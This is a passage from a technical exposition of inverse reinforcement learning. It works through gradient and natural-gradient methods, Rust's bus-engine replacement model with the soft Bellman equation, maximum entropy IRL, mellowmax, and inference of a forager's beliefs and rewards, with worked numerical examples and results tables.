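A starting guess chosen for convenience might still land on a kink. If all the weights start at zero, all actions tie in every state, and the slope depends on how the program breaks the ties. Kinks can also slow the search when it crosses them repeatedly, because the slopes on the two sides may point in quite different directions. The theorem also doesn't establish whether J has several low points.

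### Steps measured in behaviour

Ordinary gradient descent also depends on the units of the features. If we write the lake's value θ as 10η, the slope in η is ten times the slope in θ, so the program takes a step ten times as large in η. Each unit of η is worth ten units of θ, so the guess for the lake's value moves a hundred times as far.

Neu and Szepesvári avoid this with the *natural gradient*, which measures a step by how much it changes the policy. To compute it, they multiply the gradient by the inverse of a table G. Each entry in G is for a pair of weights, and sums the products of the policy's slopes with respect to those two weights. For Nora's single unknown at a guess of 2.5, G is 0.209, so the natural gradient is −0.371/0.209, or −1.78. Rewriting the value as 10η multiplies G by 100, but the step for the lake's value stays the same. Newton's method did something similar for Train's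 22 weights. Some directions in weight space leave the policy unchanged, so G may have no ordinary inverse. The program then uses a generalised inverse that ignores those directions.

### A 10 × 10 grid

The first experiment used grids of 10 × 10 squares. The agent could move in four directions, and a move succeeded 70% of the time. The reward was a weighted sum of five randomly constructed features, with weights drawn between −1 and 1. An optimal policy produced the data, which consisted of ten trajectories of 100 steps each.

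The expert in this experiment therefore always chose an optimal action. Softmax was a smooth substitute for her rule rather than a description of how she chose, so the precision doesn't measure her errors. As with Tom, only the product of the precision and the unknown weights affects the policy.

Neu and Szepesvári compared plain gradients, natural gradients and RPROP, a method that adjusts the step size for each weight as it goes, with Abbeel and Ng's max-margin algorithm. The table gives the mean error J of the optimal policy for the reward each method found, with the deviation in brackets:

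| Method | Original features | Transformed features | Perturbed features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.0011 (0.0068) | 0.0256 (0.0237) | 0.1377 (0.3428) |
| Natural gradient | 0.0051 (0.0010) | 0 (0) | 0.0163 (0.0165) |
| RPROP | 0.0130 (0.0134) | 0.0110 (0.0076) | 0.0197 (0.0179) |
| Max margin | 0.0473 (0.1476) | 0.0702 (0.0228) | 0.2473 (0.3007) |

If two policies are deterministic, J is twice the share of the expert's time spent in states where they take different actions. An error of 0.0473 therefore means that the actions differ about 2.4% of the time, and an error of 0.2473 means that they differ about 12% of the time.

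With the original features, all the methods did well on average. The plain gradient has the lowest mean error, but its deviation is six times that mean. Because errors cannot be negative, a deviation that large would require at least about 35 runs, with nearly all of them close to perfect and one much worse. The learning curves in the paper average only 10 or 25 runs, so either the mean or the deviation may be a misprint. Either way, the plain gradient's small lead over the natural gradient is not strong evidence that it is better. On the learning curves, the plain gradient did best with few observations and the natural gradient did best with many.

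Neu and Szepesvári made the transformed features by randomly mixing the original ones. The true reward was still a weighted sum of the new features, so a method that didn't depend on units should have done as well as before. The natural gradient did, but the plain gradient took longer to find good solutions. They made the perturbed features by adding random noise of up to half of each feature's maximum, so that no weights could reproduce the true reward exactly. The plain gradient and max margin then had much larger errors than the other two methods.

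Neu and Szepesvári blame the max-margin results on a hidden assumption about scale. Suppose a driver cares equally about speed and avoiding collisions, but a designer records collisions as numbers a thousand times too small. An apprentice could match the driver's recorded collisions to within 0.01 and still be worse by 10 on the driver's scale. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee assumes a limit on the true weights, which the weight on this collision feature would exceed. The guarantee is correct, but a designer who doesn't know the right scale can't tell whether it applies.

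The comparison favours the gradient methods in one respect, because they minimise disagreement with the expert's observed policy and the error measures the same kind of disagreement. Max margin is designed to match the expert's total reward, which a different policy could also achieve. But max margin had an advantage too, because Neu and Szepesvári reported the best policy it found in its first 100 iterations.

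### A boat on a small lake

The second experiment used a sailing problem devised by Vanderbei. A boat has to cross a grid of points as quickly as possible while the wind changes at random. At each point the sailor chooses one of eight directions. The time for each leg depends on the boat's angle to the wind, and changing *tack*, the side of the boat that faces the wind, adds a delay. The reward is a weighted sum of six features. Sailing directly into the wind has a weight of −100,000, while the other five weights lie between −1 and −4.

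On a 4 × 4 lake, Neu and Szepesvári measured the share of states in which the recovered policy chose a different direction from the optimal one. Natural gradients did clearly better than max margin, averaged over five runs. But this measure counts a slightly slower leg the same as a turn into the wind, even though one such turn is penalized more than thousands of ordinary legs combined.

Ratia, Montesano and Martinez-Cantin (2012), in *On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, returned to the sailing problem and also measured the reward. They replaced Neu and Szepesvári's squared error with the log-likelihood of the observed actions and kept the softmax policy computed from Q*. They compared the two objectives, using plain gradients for both, and also tested the multiplicative weights algorithm (MWAL), another method that matches feature expectations.

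They also tried three ways of computing the slope of Q*. One repeats the equation for D_k until the values settle. Another assumes that a small change in the reward leaves the policy unchanged and solves the resulting linear equations directly. Ratia and colleagues call this an approximation, but it gives the exact solution of the same equation for D_k, so wherever Q* is differentiable the two should agree. The real shortcut is to apply the equation only once and ignore everything that happens later. The expert's own total was −11.76, and the results are averages over ten runs with 5,120 expert trajectories each:

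| Method | Slope of Q* | Total reward | States matched (%) | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | Repeated | −11.76 | 93.87 | 332 |
| Likelihood | Solved directly | −11.76 | 93.91 | 53 |
| Likelihood | One step | −11.76 | 94.53 | 35 |
| Squared error | Repeated | −1,630 | 90.90 | 376 |
| Squared error | Solved directly | −2,035 | 91.05 | 48 |
| Squared error | One step | −416 | 93.91 | 37 |
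| MWAL | Repeated | −15,440 | 83.87 | 523 |
| MWAL | Solved directly | −395 | 85.43 | 48 |
| MWAL | One step | −16,814 | 86.29 | 35 |

The policy learned with the likelihood matched the expert's reward in all three versions. With the squared error, the policy agreed with the expert's in almost as many states but lost hundreds or thousands of points, mainly because of a few moves against the wind.

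Part of the reason may be that the two criteria respond differently to a confident mistake. Suppose the expert always takes one of two actions, and the current guess gives that action a probability of 0.001. The slope of the log-likelihood in the difference between their action values is 0.999β per observation. The slope of the squared error has a magnitude of only 0.004β, because it contains the probability as a factor. Gradient descent on the squared error can therefore stay for a long time near a guess that is badly wrong about a few states. Ratia and colleagues found that it got stuck at local minima more often.

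Solving for the slopes directly cut the time for likelihood from 332 seconds to 53. The large change in MWAL's reward is harder to explain, since both versions should have used the same feature expectations. The repeated calculation may have stopped before its values settled. Ratia and colleagues say the effect needs further investigation.

They also built two grids with more structure, because with random rewards a method often does well just by finding the goal. On one, the agent had to follow a narrow passage past a pit. The expert's total was 0.996, and the likelihood method reached 0.987. The other methods scored above 0.95 with the full slopes. On the other grid, the agent had to keep to certain paths, and all three methods came close to the expert's 0.936. With the one-step shortcut, MWAL failed on both grids, while the likelihood method's results hardly changed.

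### A planning problem at every step

For Tom's dinners, a gradient step required computing a few exponentials, but here each step starts by solving a planning problem for the new guess. A run of 1,000 iterations on the sailing problem therefore solves 1,000 planning problems. Neu and Szepesvári call this a significant barrier to using the method. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm and maximum margin planning also call a planner at every iteration, so the barrier is not specific to softmax.

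The Lipschitz result suggests that the planner can save computation by starting from its previous solution, since a small change in θ changes Q* only slightly. Neu and Szepesvári propose updating the plan and the weights in parallel. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Using Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) presents a more recent method for agents who also plan smoothly. It first estimates the agent's choice probabilities and then finds the reward by repeated regression.

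Junca and Leiva (2025), in *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization*, avoid the repeated planning while keeping a hard-maximising model. *Inverse optimisation* asks which objective would make an observed solution optimal. They work with costs instead of rewards. Let c(s, a) be the cost of an action and u(s) the lowest total cost the agent can expect from state s. Then for every state and action,

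c(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) u(s′) − u(s) ≥ 0

The left side is how much more action a costs than the best plan. If the expert is optimal, it is zero for every action she takes. Both conditions are linear in the unknown costs and values, so the observer can look for c and u together without solving for the plan first.

A cost of zero everywhere satisfies these conditions too. Junca and Leiva therefore start from a prior guess ĉ and choose the costs closest to it that make the expert optimal. If she makes mistakes, there may be no suitable costs near the prior, so they minimise

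α × (squared distance from c to ĉ) + (the expert's average excess cost)

while keeping the inequality above. A large α gives more weight to the prior and a small one to the expert's behaviour. With α at 0, the all-zero cost is again a perfect answer.

To solve this, they introduce a non-negative weight m(s, a) for each inequality. At the solution, these weights are the frequencies with which an optimal agent would visit each state and take each action. The program lowers the objective by changing c and u, and raises it by changing m. The slope with respect to one cost is

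2α(c(s, a) − ĉ(s, a)) + m_E(s, a) − m(s, a)

where m_E is the expert's frequency. Apart from the pull towards the prior, this is an observed frequency minus a predicted one, as in the gradient for Tom's dinners. There is no kink, because the frequencies are now unknowns with their own gradient, and the program adjusts them a little at each step instead of solving for the best plan. It needs many steps, however. For a positive α, their upper limit on the number grows with the cube of the number of states and the square of the number of actions.

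One of their examples is a shop that can hold 15 units of a product and sells about 10 a day. The best policy is to restock to 14 units. The expert in the example behaves as if ordering and holding were more expensive than they are, so she keeps too little stock. With α at 0.1, the method gave these results:

| | Cost of ordering | Cost of holding | Selling price |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 3 | 0.5 | 15 |
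| Values that explain the expert | 5 | 8 | 15 |
| Prior | 4 | 2 | 14 |
| Learned values | 3.4 | 2.3 | 14.1 |

The learned policy orders the same amounts as the best one except at the five highest stock levels, where it orders one or two units. But the learned values are close to the prior, and the learned holding cost is further from the true value than the prior was. Most of the correction to the expert's mistake therefore probably came from the prior.

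Junca and Leiva also tested a grid world with a prior that marked half of the obstacles and half of the goals. With α at 0.001 or 0.005, the learned policy was almost the same as with no prior, but the learned costs were closer to the true ones. When they made α too large, the learned costs began to leave out obstacles that the prior had not marked.

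## Replacing bus engines: planning that is smooth at every step

Harold Zurcher managed maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Every month he decided which buses would get a new engine. A replacement cost several thousand dollars, but an old engine cost more to run and was more likely to break down with passengers on board. Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, used ten years of Zurcher's records to infer how costly he thought an ageing engine was, including the goodwill lost through breakdowns, which the company's bills didn't show.

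Zurcher had to plan ahead like the hiker Nora, because an engine he kept this month would be more worn next month. Neu and Szepesvári's gradient for such problems had kinks because the plan still contained a hard maximum. Rust's model has a smooth maximum at every future step, which removes the kinks.

### Why one mileage limit does not fit

Rust fitted his model to the records of 104 buses, which contain 8,156 monthly decisions and 60 engine replacements. He began with a simpler model in which only mileage matters. The best plan is then to replace every engine once it passes a certain mileage. Zurcher's behaviour under this hard-maximising rule could reveal only that limit, so, as Rust points out, an observer could estimate at most one number about costs.

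The records rule this model out, because no single mileage limit gives them a probability above zero. Among the 37 buses bought in 1975, Zurcher replaced one engine after 121,300 miles and another after 387,300. Five other buses were still on their first engine after more than 310,000 miles.

Rust attributes the apparent randomness in Zurcher's decisions to information that Zurcher had and the observer lacks, as McFadden did with commuters. For example, a driver may have reported that a bus was running smoothly, or all the service bays may have been full. Rust objects that adding random errors to the decisions afterwards would be inconsistent, because the economist would assume that Zurcher always chooses the best action when computing his plan, but not when analysing the data.

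### The soft Bellman equation

Let s be an engine's mileage, a the decision to keep or replace it, and r(s, a) the part of the reward that the observer can calculate. Each month, each action also has a hidden part, which is an independent Gumbel draw with a mean of 0 and a precision of 1. Zurcher sees this month's draws before he decides, but not next month's. He does know that he will see next month's draws before he has to choose again. The future is therefore worth the expected value of the best option, which for Gumbel noise is the log-sum-exp of the action values:

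V(s) = log Σ_a exp(Q(s, a))

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

Together these form the *soft Bellman equation*. The ordinary Bellman equation has max Q(s, a) in place of the log-sum-exp. Zurcher takes action a with probability exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)), which is the softmax rule.

The equation assumes that, once the observer knows next month's mileage, this month's hidden information doesn't help predict next month's hidden information. Rust admits that this is a strong assumption. It would be false if a mechanic noticed a failing part and Zurcher put off the repair, because the same part would affect his decision again a month later.

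When planning has no last month, Q appears on both sides of the equation, and a program has to find values that satisfy it. Exactly one set of values does. The slopes of log-sum-exp are the choice probabilities, which add up to 1, so if no action value changes by more than δ, V changes by at most δ. Discounting lowers that bound to γδ. A program can therefore start from any guess and repeatedly substitute its current values into the right-hand side, getting closer to the solution each round.

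### Two months by hand

Suppose a manager plans for two months, without discounting. A worn engine costs c a month to run. A replacement costs 3, and the new engine then costs nothing to run. If he still has the worn engine in the second month, he can keep it for c or replace it for 3.

Let c be 2. The second month with a worn engine is worth log(exp(−2) + exp(−3)), or −1.69. Keeping the engine in the first month is therefore worth −2 − 1.69 = −3.69, while replacing it is worth −3. The softmax rule gives replacement a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−0.69)), or 0.665.

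To find the slope, suppose that c rises slightly. Keeping the engine becomes worse by that amount in the first month, and by the same amount in the second month if the manager keeps it again, which he does with probability 0.731. The value of keeping the engine therefore falls at a rate of 1.731, and the probability of replacement rises at a rate of 0.665 × 0.335 × 1.731 = 0.385.

| Monthly cost c | Probability of replacing now | Slope in c | Hard maximiser |
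|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.245 | 0.348 | keeps |
| 1.5 | 0.450 | 0.450 | indifferent |
| 2 | 0.665 | 0.385 | replaces |
| 3 | 0.909 | 0.124 | replaces |

A hard maximiser compares 2c with 3, so he switches at c = 1.5, and his choice probability has zero slope in c on either side of that point.

### The slope of a plan without an end

Rust's model has no last month to work back from, so he needs the slope of the self-consistent solution. Let D_k(s, a) again stand for the slope of Q(s, a) with respect to an unknown θ_k. Differentiating both lines of the soft Bellman equation gives

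D_k(s, a) = ∂r(s, a)/∂θ_k + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) Σ_b π(b | s′) D_k(s′, b)

where π(b | s′) is the softmax probability of action b next month. Neu and Szepesvári's equation had only the best next action in place of the average over b. Here two actions that tie simply have equal weights, and the weights change smoothly on either side of the tie.

The equation is linear in D_k, so a program can solve it directly. Let M be the table of probabilities of moving from one state and action to the next state and action. Then

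D_k = (I − γM)⁻¹ ∂r/∂θ_k

The inverse exists because each row of M adds up to 1 and γ is below 1.

The same inverse also speeds up the search for Q. If T(Q) is the right-hand side of the soft Bellman equation, each step of Newton's method replaces Q with Q + (I − γM)⁻¹(T(Q) − Q). Rust used a monthly discount factor of 0.9999, at which applying T repeatedly could take about 23,000 rounds to reduce the error tenfold, but Newton's method found the solution in two steps. Once the program has found Q, it also has nearly everything it needs to compute the slopes.

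Rust's *nested fixed point algorithm* puts this calculation inside a search for the costs:

1. For the current guess at the costs, it solves the soft Bellman equation.
2. It computes the log-likelihood of Zurcher's decisions and its gradient.
3. It moves the guess uphill and returns to step 1.

He divided mileage into 90 intervals of 5,000 miles. On an IBM PC, solving the equation took about a minute, and computing the likelihood and gradient for some 16,000 monthly records took another three.

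### What Zurcher's decisions revealed

Rust preferred a simple model in which an engine's monthly cost rises linearly with its mileage. The two unknowns are the rate of this increase and the cost of a replacement. He estimated both in units of the hidden noise, because choices alone do not identify the scale of the costs. Zurcher had told him what a replacement cost in dollars, and dividing that amount by the estimated replacement cost gives the dollar value of one unit. The last row of the table uses this conversion. Standard errors are in brackets.

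| | Buses from 1979–83 | Buses from 1975 |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement cost, in units | 11.73 (2.60) | 10.08 (1.58) |
| Added monthly cost per 5,000 miles, in thousandths of a unit | 4.83 (1.79) | 2.29 (0.64) |
| Replacement cost, in dollars | 9,499 | 7,513 |
| Added monthly cost per 5,000 miles, in dollars | 3.91 | 1.71 |

By Zurcher's reckoning, a newer bus with 200,000 miles on its engine therefore cost about $156 a month more to run than one with a fresh engine. For an older bus, the difference was about $68. This fits what he did, since he replaced engines in the newer buses sooner even though each replacement cost more. The hidden part of the cost varied much more, with a standard deviation of about $1,000 a month for the newer buses, so mileage explains only a small part of when he replaced engines.

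Rust also tested whether Zurcher looked ahead at all. With γ at 0, a manager replaces an engine only when this month's running cost exceeds the price of a new one. Under the straight-line cost model, setting γ to 0 fits the data from all 104 buses clearly worse than assuming Zurcher looked ahead. If he hadn't looked ahead, a gap that large would arise by chance only about 0.035% of the time. *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?* (Ferrall, 2023) corrected discrepancies in how earlier researchers had processed the data. The corrections changed the estimates modestly and the test results hardly at all.

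But the result depends on the straight line. Rust also fitted other cost curves, and their log-likelihoods for the replacement decisions were:

| Cost curve | Looks ahead (γ = 0.9999) | Does not look ahead (γ = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | −300.25 | −306.64 |
| Cubic | −296.52 | −296.41 |
| Any shape | −261.64 | −261.64 |

The two models fit about equally well with a cubic curve and exactly equally well with an unrestricted one. A short-sighted manager with the right costs would have made the same decisions. The better argument for foresight is that those costs are hard to believe. In the straight-line model, a short-sighted Zurcher would have to think an engine with 200,000 miles cost about $3,100 a month more than a fresh one. At that rate, a replacement would pay for itself in under three months.

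### The same model from maximum entropy

Computer scientists derived the soft Bellman equation in a different way. Suppose an observer knows the average features of an expert's behaviour, such as the number of months with a worn engine, and wants to predict the behaviour itself. Many policies produce the same averages. *Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning* selects the most random of these policies, measuring randomness by *entropy*, −Σ p log p. Ziebart and colleagues introduced the method in 2008 and applied it to the routes of taxi drivers.

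If each action has only one possible result, we can apply this to whole plans. Let f_i be the list of feature totals for plan i and p_i its probability. To maximise the entropy while keeping the average features fixed, we give each feature a multiplier θ_k and set the slope with respect to each p_i to zero. This gives log p_i = θ · f_i − constant, or

p_i = exp(θ · f_i) / Σ_j exp(θ · f_j)

This is softmax over plans, and the multipliers are the reward weights. At c = 2, the two-month manager's three plans have totals of −3 (replace at once), −5 (keep, then replace) and −4 (keep twice). Softmax gives them probabilities of 0.665, 0.090 and 0.245. The first matches the earlier 0.665, so choosing a whole plan by softmax is equivalent to choosing month by month with the soft Bellman equation.

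The gradient is again an observed total minus a predicted one. Suppose ten buses start with worn engines. The manager replaces six engines at once, keeps one for a month before replacing it, and keeps three for both months. Together, the buses run for a total of seven months with worn engines. At a guess of c = 2, the model predicts 5.79 months, so the engines seem cheaper to keep than the observer thought, and the guess should fall. The prediction reaches seven at c = 1.84. As with Tom's dinners, the log-likelihood is concave in the weights, so there are no other peaks.

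When actions have uncertain results, softmax over whole plans would treat chance outcomes as if the manager could choose them. Ziebart's 2010 version avoids this by measuring only the randomness of the actions, given what has happened so far. Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates*, prove that this version is equivalent to Rust's algorithm when the reward is a weighted sum of features. Both give the same policy and gradient, even though Ziebart assumes nothing about hidden costs.

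They also share the red-bus problem. If two identical replacement engines are available each month and the model counts them as separate options, the probability of replacing immediately rises from 0.665 to 0.758. In a long plan, this bonus for duplicate options can accumulate at every step.

### When random choices are mistakes

Log-sum-exp treats the variation in future choices as useful, because the manager will have good reasons that the observer can't see. If the variation comes from mistakes, a manager who foresees them should count them as a cost. The future is then worth the average of the action values, weighted by the softmax probabilities:

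Σ_a π(a | s) Q(s, a)

Evans and colleagues define an agent that plans in this way. For the two-month manager with a c of 2, the second month with a worn engine is worth −1.69 under log-sum-exp, −2 if he expects to choose perfectly and −2.27 if he expects mistakes. He replaces the engine at once with probability 0.665, 0.731 or 0.781 respectively. An observer who assumes the wrong kind of planning will therefore infer the wrong running cost, even if the softmax rule for the current month is right.

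Kavosh Asadi and Michael Littman warn of a more serious problem in *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning*. When planning has no last step, the weighted average can have more than one self-consistent solution. A small example shows how this happens. Suppose that someone can stay in a job that is worth 0.2 a month to her or leave for good, which is worth 0. Her discount factor is 0.98 and her precision is 1. If x is the value of staying, then

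x = 0.2 + 0.98 × x / (1 + exp(−x))

This holds when x is 0.52, 2.99 or 9.98. At 0.52, she expects a 37% chance of leaving by mistake each month, which makes staying worth so little that she does leave that often. At 9.98, she almost never leaves, so staying is worth nearly as much as the job would be if she kept it forever. A program that repeats the calculation ends at 0.52 if it starts below 2.99 and at 9.98 if it starts above. With log-sum-exp, the only solution is 10.00.

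The extra solutions can also remove the slope that softmax is supposed to provide. When the monthly value of the job rises past about 0.30, the lower solution disappears. If the program always starts from 0, the value of staying that it computes then jumps from about 1.4 to 15, and the probability of staying jumps with it. The jump is possible because the slopes of the weighted average, unlike those of log-sum-exp, can add up to more than 1 in absolute value. A small change in next month's values can then cause a larger change in this month's, even after discounting.

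Asadi and Littman found two solutions in a problem with two states, at a precision of 16.55. A standard learning algorithm kept moving back and forth between them. They then planned for 200 randomly generated problems. With the weighted average, the program failed to finish within 1,000 rounds in eight of them and found more than one solution in three. It had neither problem with *mellowmax*, their alternative, which is log-sum-exp with the sum replaced by a plain average:

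(1/ω) log((1/n) Σ_a exp(ωQ(s, a)))

Here ω is the precision and n is the number of actions. Mellowmax equals log-sum-exp at the same precision minus (log n)/ω. The subtraction removes the bonus for having more options but leaves the slopes unchanged, so mellowmax also has a single solution.

These failures were uncommon, and they can't occur when the number of steps is fixed, because a program can then work backwards from the last step. In that case, an observer who believes that people foresee their own mistakes can still use the weighted average.

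### Learning the costs without forecasting mileage

Rust's algorithm solves a planning problem for every guess at the costs. In 1993 Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller found a way to avoid this by rearranging the softmax rule:

V(s) = Q(s, a) − log π(a | s)

In the second month of the example, replacing the engine is worth −3 and has a probability of 0.269. The worn engine's future is therefore worth −3 − log 0.269, or −1.69, as before. An observer who has counted how often managers replace engines in each state can calculate the value of the future from those frequencies. The estimate is less reliable for states that rarely occur in the data, but the observer can improve it by fitting the costs, predicting new choice frequencies and repeating. According to Sanghvi and colleagues, this usually takes fewer than ten rounds and leads to Rust's answer if the first frequencies are close enough.

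These methods still need the probability of every next state. That is easy for Zurcher's buses, which moved up by zero, one or two mileage intervals a month, but very hard when a state consists of many measurements. Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2026), in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, avoid estimating these probabilities. They fit Q directly, for example with a neural network, by minimising the sum of two terms:

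- the negative log-likelihood of the observed choices, which fixes the differences between the action values in each state
- the squared error in the soft Bellman equation for one *anchor action* in each state, whose reward the observer already knows, which fixes their level

Replacing the engine could be the anchor, since its price is on the bill.

Each record contains only one next state, but the Bellman equation needs the average over all possible next states. Suppose that the anchor's reward is 0, there is no discounting, and the next state is worth −2 or −6 with equal probability. The correct Q is −4, but the value of the recorded next state is always 2 above or below it, so the squared gap averages 4 even when Q is correct. A program that minimised the squared gap could reduce it by making the two next states' values more alike than they are.

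Kang and colleagues therefore train another function, ζ(s, a), to predict V of the next state. The program subtracts ζ's average squared error, which estimates the unwanted 4. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes a procedure that alternates between improving ζ by ordinary regression and taking a gradient step on Q with ζ held fixed. At the end, the program computes each reward as Q(s, a) − γζ(s, a).

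Kang and colleagues call their method globally convergent, although the loss is generally not convex in Q. Their proof uses the *Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition*, which requires that for some positive number m,

½ × (length of the gradient)² ≥ m × (current loss − lowest possible loss)

The slope is then zero only where the loss is lowest, so gradient descent can't stop at a false minimum. Many different settings of the network may share that lowest loss.

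The guarantee holds only if the network can represent the true Q and the search stays in a region that contains a best-fitting parameter setting. Within that region, the parameters must be able to move the predictions at all the observed points independently, which requires at least as many parameters as there are such points. The proof covers sufficiently wide networks, with high probability over their random starting values. But a network this flexible can also fit chance patterns in the sample. If a state occurs only once in the data, maximizing the log-likelihood alone would push the value of the chosen action up without limit, as with Jules's peach. So a best-fitting setting is not guaranteed to exist nearby.

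The optimisation error shrinks with the fourth root of the number of steps, so halving it can take sixteen times as many. The statistical error shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, the same rate as for Rust's algorithm. Kang and colleagues tested the method on simulated versions of the bus problem, including one with very many possible states, for which they knew the true rewards. They report that it matched or outperformed existing methods.

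### What smooth behaviour leaves undetermined

The anchor action is necessary because softmax behaviour does not determine the rewards, even with unlimited data. Choose any number φ(s) for each state, and add

γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) φ(s′) − φ(s)

to the reward of every action in that state. The soft Bellman equation then lowers every action value in state s by φ(s). The differences between them stay the same, so the choice probabilities do too. Hard-maximising behaviour is also unchanged, and the alternative rewards for Nora's hike were an example of this.

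Softmax behaviour still reveals much more than optimal behaviour, because it also shows how much better one action is than the other at each mileage. With 90 mileage intervals and two actions, there are 180 rewards to infer. The 90 choice probabilities give 90 equations, so the observer has to supply another 90. Rust got 89 of them by assuming that a replacement costs the same at every mileage, and the last by setting the running cost of a new engine to zero.

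Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar proved in 2002 that an observer who knows one action's reward in every state, the discount factor and the transition probabilities can recover the other rewards. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch later rediscovered the condition for maximum entropy models, according to Kang and colleagues. The observer cannot tell from the data whether the rewards assumed for that one action are wrong, because any assumed values are consistent with the same behaviour.

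Whether a wrong anchor matters depends on what the observer wants to predict. Suppose the two-month manager's running cost and replacement price may both differ between months. In truth, running the engine costs 2 in both months and a replacement always costs 3. An observer instead concludes that running the engine costs 1 in the first month and 3 in the second, and that the price of a replacement rises from 3 to 4. Every plan has the same total cost under the observer's figures as under the true ones, so both explain the manager's behaviour equally well.

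If the city now pays 1 towards any replacement in the first month, both sets of costs predict that the manager will replace the engine at once with probability 0.844. Behaviour can therefore still be predicted when a change only adds a known amount to the reward, although Kang and colleagues say that rewards with this ambiguity make it impossible to predict behaviour under changed conditions. If the company will instead scrap half its buses after the first month, at random and at no cost, the true costs give a probability of 0.46 and the observer's give 0.34, because the observer has moved part of the cost into a later month that the bus may not reach. With records from before and after such a change, the observer could tell which set of costs was wrong.

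## Agents whose mistakes are systematic

Under the softmax rule, mistakes are random. But an animal with a wrong idea of its surroundings will tend to repeat the same mistake. *Inverse Rational Control* (Wu, Schrater and Pitkow, 2018) simulates a forager that moves between two boxes in which food comes and goes. The forager chooses sensibly given its beliefs, but it is wrong about how often food appears. An observer who wants to know what the forager values must therefore also work out what it believes.

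### A forager and two food boxes

At each time step, an empty box gains food with one fixed probability, and a full box loses it with another. The forager can't see inside the boxes, but each box shows one of five colours, and redder colours are more common when the box contains food. With the true settings, the reddest colour is about five times as likely when the box has food as when it's empty. The forager can walk, wait, or push a button to open the box in front of it.

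| | True value | Forager's belief |
|---|---|---|
| Box 1: food appears | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Box 1: food disappears | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Box 2: food appears | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Box 2: food disappears | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Colour settings | 0.40 and 0.60 | 0.42 and 0.66 |

The forager gets a utility of 1 from food and 0.2 from resting at a spot between the boxes. Pushing the button lowers its utility by 0.3, and walking from one box to the other lowers it by 0.4.

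A *partially observable Markov decision process* is a Markov decision process in which the agent gets only clues about the state. Wu and colleagues turn it back into an ordinary one by using the forager's belief, the probability it gives to each box being full, as the state. When the forager opens a box, it takes any food inside, so its belief for that box drops to 0. If we ignore the colours, a belief b then changes in each step to

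b + (1 − b) × (chance of appearing) − b × (chance of disappearing)

For box 1, the forager's belief is 0.34 after two steps, 0.55 after five and 0.65 after ten. With the true rates it would be 0.27, 0.50 and 0.67. The forager is too optimistic soon after emptying a box and slightly too pessimistic after a long wait.

### Softmax in place of the best action

The observer wants to know how the probability of each action changes with θ, the list of the forager's rewards, costs and believed rates. Wu and colleagues point out that an optimal policy puts all the probability on one action (a *delta function*), so the derivative does not exist, though strictly it is zero except at ties, as in the graph of Jules's choice. They replace the optimal policy with a softmax that has a small temperature, which they estimate along with the other parameters. The simulated forager does choose by softmax, at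 a temperature of 0.2 (a precision of 5), so it makes some random mistakes as well as systematic ones.

It plans with the softmax-weighted average of its future action values, not with Rust's log-sum-exp. This adds a term to the slope D of an action value:

D(b, a) = c(b, a) + γ Σ_b′ P(b′ | b, a) Σ_a′ [π(a′ | b′) D(b′, a′) + Q(b′, a′) ∂π(a′ | b′)/∂θ]

Here b′ is the next belief, and c covers the direct effect of θ on the reward and on the chance of reaching each belief. The last term, which Rust's equation doesn't have, covers changes in the forager's future choices. The slope of π is a linear function of D, by the softmax derivative, so a program can still find D by solving linear equations.

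With this average, a solution of the planning equation can disappear as θ changes, as in the job example, and the equations for D then no longer hold. The forager's results show no sign of this, but an observer who uses this kind of planning should check for it.

### Fitting beliefs and rewards together

The observer sees the colours, the forager's position, its actions and any food it gets. The beliefs remain hidden, because Wu and colleagues divide them into intervals and let them drift at random between neighbouring ones. To deal with this, they use *expectation maximisation*, a method that alternates between two steps:

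1. For the current guess at θ, the program computes how probable each belief was at each moment, given everything the forager saw and did.
2. It uses these probabilities as weights to average the log-likelihood over the possible beliefs, and moves θ up the gradient of this average.

The average has one part for the actions, which depends on both the rewards and the believed rates, and another for the changes in belief, which depends only on the believed rates. At the current guess, the average's gradient equals the gradient of the log-likelihood of the observed data alone. A single small move in step 2 is therefore the same as a step of ordinary gradient ascent on that log-likelihood. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the search may end at a local maximum.

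They ran the method on 5,000 time steps of behaviour. They plot the recovered values against the forager's own instead of listing them, and say that the two are close and that more data would reduce the discrepancies. The plot's caption mentions higher appearance rates and lower disappearance rates, offset by a higher cost of pushing the button. The forager believes disappearance rates are higher than they are, so the caption probably describes how the estimates differ from the forager's values, not how the forager's beliefs differ from the true rates.

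Beliefs and costs can offset each other because both affect how soon the forager opens a box. Suppose a simpler forager always stays at box 1, ignores the colours and looks only one step ahead. Opening the box is worth its belief minus the cost of the button, and waiting is worth 0. These are its probabilities of opening the box, at a precision of 5, under two different explanations:

| Steps since it last opened the box | Wrong beliefs, cost 0.30 | Correct beliefs, cost 0.23 |
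|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.90 |

An observer who assumed the forager's beliefs were correct would underestimate how much pushing the button bothers it. The two explanations differ most after long waits, but this forager reaches the fifth step without opening the box only about once in 40 waits. In the full task, trips to the other box create longer gaps, and the forager's responses to the colours give further evidence.

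Wu and colleagues also simulated a forager with the recovered values. It chose each action about as often as the original did, spent similar amounts of time in each place and left similar intervals between pushes. This similarity is only weak evidence that the recovered values are correct, because two foragers with different beliefs and costs can behave almost identically.

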